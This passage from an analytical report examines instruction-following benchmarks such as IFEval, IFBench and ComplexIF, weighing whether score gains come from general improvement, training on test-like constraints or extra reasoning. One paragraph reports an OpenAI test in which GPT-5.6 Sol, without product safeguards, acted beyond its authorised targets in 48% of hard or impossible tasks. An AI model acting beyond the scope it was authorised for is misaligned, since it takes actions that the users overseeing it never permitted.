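However, an agent can also lose points on such a task by misusing an app's interface or adding up a column wrongly, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent disregarded an instruction or lacked a skill. IFBench was narrower, but a failure on it meant that the answer had broken a constraint.

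Developers have also led their announcements with other results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the model as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* opens with FrontierMath (difficult mathematics), ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments) and ExploitBench (computer security). The model scored 98% to 100% on all three, and OpenAI notes that these scores reach the limit of what the tests can measure.

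The same OpenAI page reports a result closely related to instruction following. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were authorised to act on. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI offers this as evidence that Astra understands users' intent better and behaves better. The result is stronger evidence of better behaviour than of better understanding, since an agent can stay within its limits without understanding why the user set them. Because Astra scored 0%, the test cannot show any improvement in later models.

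### Better models, practice or more reasoning

The rise in scores could come from general improvement in the models, from training on the kinds of constraint that the tests use, or from more reasoning before the models answer. The best way to separate these explanations is to compare successive models from one developer under the same conditions. *ComplexIF* allows three such comparisons.

| Older and newer model | Thinking mode | Program-checked tasks | Checklist tasks |
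|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | on | 25.6% → 26.2% | 69.7% → 71.5% |
| Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 27B | off | 11.9% → 22.2% | 55.4% → 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B | off | 22.2% → 28.8% | 63.7% → 64.0% |

Claude Sonnet hardly changed from version 4.5 to 4.6. It passed about eight more of the 1,245 program-checked tasks, which could easily be chance, and met almost the same share of individual constraints (38.4%, then 38.3%). On the checklist tasks, all three judges scored Sonnet 4.6 higher, by 1.1 to 2.7 points, but it met slightly fewer individual requirements (92.5% against 93.1%). It passed more checklist tasks because its failures fell in fewer of them. A new version of a model can apparently bring no clear gain in meeting constraints, although one update is limited evidence.

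Qwen's scores rose much more. Qwen3.5 27B scored nearly twice as high as Qwen3 32B on the program-checked measure, with fewer parameters and with thinking off, so neither size nor longer reasoning explains the gain. The checklist score also rose, by eight points, which suggests the improvement extends beyond constraints a program can check.

From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6, by contrast, the program-checked score on ComplexIF rose by 6.6 points while the checklist score did not change. Further training on verifiable constraints could explain this pattern, but it is probably not the whole explanation. ComplexIF takes its constraints from IFBench, so such training should also have raised the IFBench score, which rose by only one point under loose scoring and fell by 0.7 under strict scoring.

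The evidence that models have been trained for the test is stronger for IFEval, because developers have described the training. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many technical reports have a section on improving the skill IFEval tests, usually by generating training data for it. The report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes building such data by combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraint types.

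Training with verifier rewards raised Tulu 3, a small model, to almost 13 points above GPT-4's 2023 score on IFEval, but the same kind of training made the model's answers to open-ended requests worse. A model's IFEval score can therefore rise by most of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 without the model improving more broadly.

Gains on IFBench are harder to attribute to training on the test's own constraint types. Its constraints and checkers have been public since July 2025, so developers could have trained on them, but this doesn't show that they did. They could also have gained a good deal by training on related constraints instead. Training Tulu 3 with verifier rewards on other constraint types raised its score from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's "words" category, which includes such demands as using only words of prime length.

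The evidence is clearest for reasoning, because testers can switch it on and off in the same model. Thinking mode raised Qwen3.5 27B by 15 points on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks. A similar gain on IFBench would take its loose score from 44.7% to about 60%. That would be a large step towards the leaders, but reasoning would not explain the remaining gap of more than 20 points. The scores of models that don't reason also suggest that reasoning matters. Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, scored 55.0% with thinking off, not far above the leading models of early 2025.

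More reasoning probably stops helping at some point. Artificial Analysis runs Grok 4.3 at both medium and high reasoning settings, and the medium setting leads on IFBench. If it also tested the high setting on IFBench, the extra reasoning did not raise the score.

Training on the types of constraint that IFEval tests probably accounts for much of the rise in IFEval scores, and reasoning probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise on IFBench. General improvement is the hardest of the three causes to isolate, because developers change the data, the training method and often the model's size together. A direct test would run several generations of one model family, with reasoning on and off, on IFEval, IFBench and constraints written after the newest model was trained.

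### Why the scores do not join into one curve

In the tests described earlier, GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, 77.9% on AdvancedIF, 73.7% on the English half of Inverse IFEval and 44.9% on Implicit Intelligence. Each score depends on which tasks the designers chose and how they scored them, so none of these is the model's real level of instruction following.

Designers choose tasks that challenge current models, since a test that every model passes is useless. IFBench's designers chose challenging constraints, and MultiChallenge's kept only conversations that several leading models had failed. ComplexIF's designers can make the test harder as models improve by adding constraints or turns. Scores on a new test therefore start low, largely by design. The best score is 83.3% on IFBench and 48.4% on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, but this drop doesn't mean that models have become worse.

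Examination boards can compare one year's paper with the next by including some of the same questions in both or giving both to the same candidates. Seven open models provide a small link of this kind between IFBench and ComplexIF because they were tested on both. Their pass rates on ComplexIF were between 46% and 67% of their strict prompt-level rates on IFBench. A model that scores 50% on IFBench could therefore be expected to score anywhere from 23% to 34% on ComplexIF, a range wider than the whole gain from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6. The models' ranking was more consistent across the two benchmarks than their scores were, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but this figure is rough because it is based on only seven models.

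Someone would have to run old and new models on one test with the same settings to produce a proper curve, and developers would have to keep their old models available. The testing would be fairly easy with ComplexIF, because scoring another model takes only its final answers and the existing checkers and judges. There would be two curves, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the constraints that programs check and Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the requirements that judges grade.
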